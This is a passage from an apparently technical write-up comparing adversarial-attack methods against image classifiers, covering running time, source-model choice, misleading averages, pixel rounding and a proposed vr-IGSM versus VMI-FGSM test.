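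Counting gradient evaluations also leaves out memory use and parallel computation. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, a run took 20.7 seconds with I-FGSM, 20.9 with MI-FGSM, 21.3 with PGD and 288.4 with NCS. NCS also needed about 1.7 times as much graphics memory. Five minutes hardly matters to an attacker who makes a few images, but a fourteenfold increase in running time would usually rule a method out for adversarial training, which attacks every image in every pass through the data.

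### Other differences between the tests

The choice of source model can matter as much as doubling ε. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 36.8% of the time with ResNet-34 as the source model at ε = 8/255, and 37.4% of the time with ResNet-50 at 16/255. Even results from the same architecture may not be comparable if the weights differ. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.

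Average scores can also mislead when they include the source models. In the targeted ensemble test, plain averaging scored 26.2% overall and SVRE 9.6%, but nearly all of plain averaging's score came from the four source models. Against the transformers, which neither attack had used, plain averaging succeeded 0.6% of the time and SVRE 3.9%.

File format is a smaller problem. Many studies test adversarial examples with decimal pixel values, but an attacker often has to save the image with whole-number values from 0 to 255. Ten steps of 1.6 can leave a pixel at a fractional value, and saving the image rounds it. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them.

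### Indirect evidence on vr-IGSM

Under ℓ∞, I-FGSM and PGD use the same update rule and differ only in their starting point, and they transferred about equally well in the ResNet-34 tests. Since vr-IGSM transferred much better than I-FGSM with the same compute, it should also transfer better than PGD.

The comparison with VMI-FGSM is much less certain. The benchmark's closest substitute for vr-IGSM with momentum is SMI-FGRM, a 2022 method that averages gradients from randomly displaced copies of the current image and adds momentum. SMI-FGRM scored higher than VMI-FGSM against convolutional networks (71.9% to 65.0%) and defended models (43.7% to 40.8%) but lower against transformers (41.9% to 46.7%), so neither is clearly better. SMI-FGRM also differs from vr-IGSM with momentum because it rescales the gradients instead of taking only their signs, and makes each copy by adding noise to the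 previous one.

A simple, direct test would compare vr-IGSM with momentum against VMI-FGSM, with both attacks drawing their noise from the same distribution. Over ten steps, vr-IGSM with 21 noisy copies per step and VMI-FGSM with 20 neighbours would each use 210 gradient evaluations.
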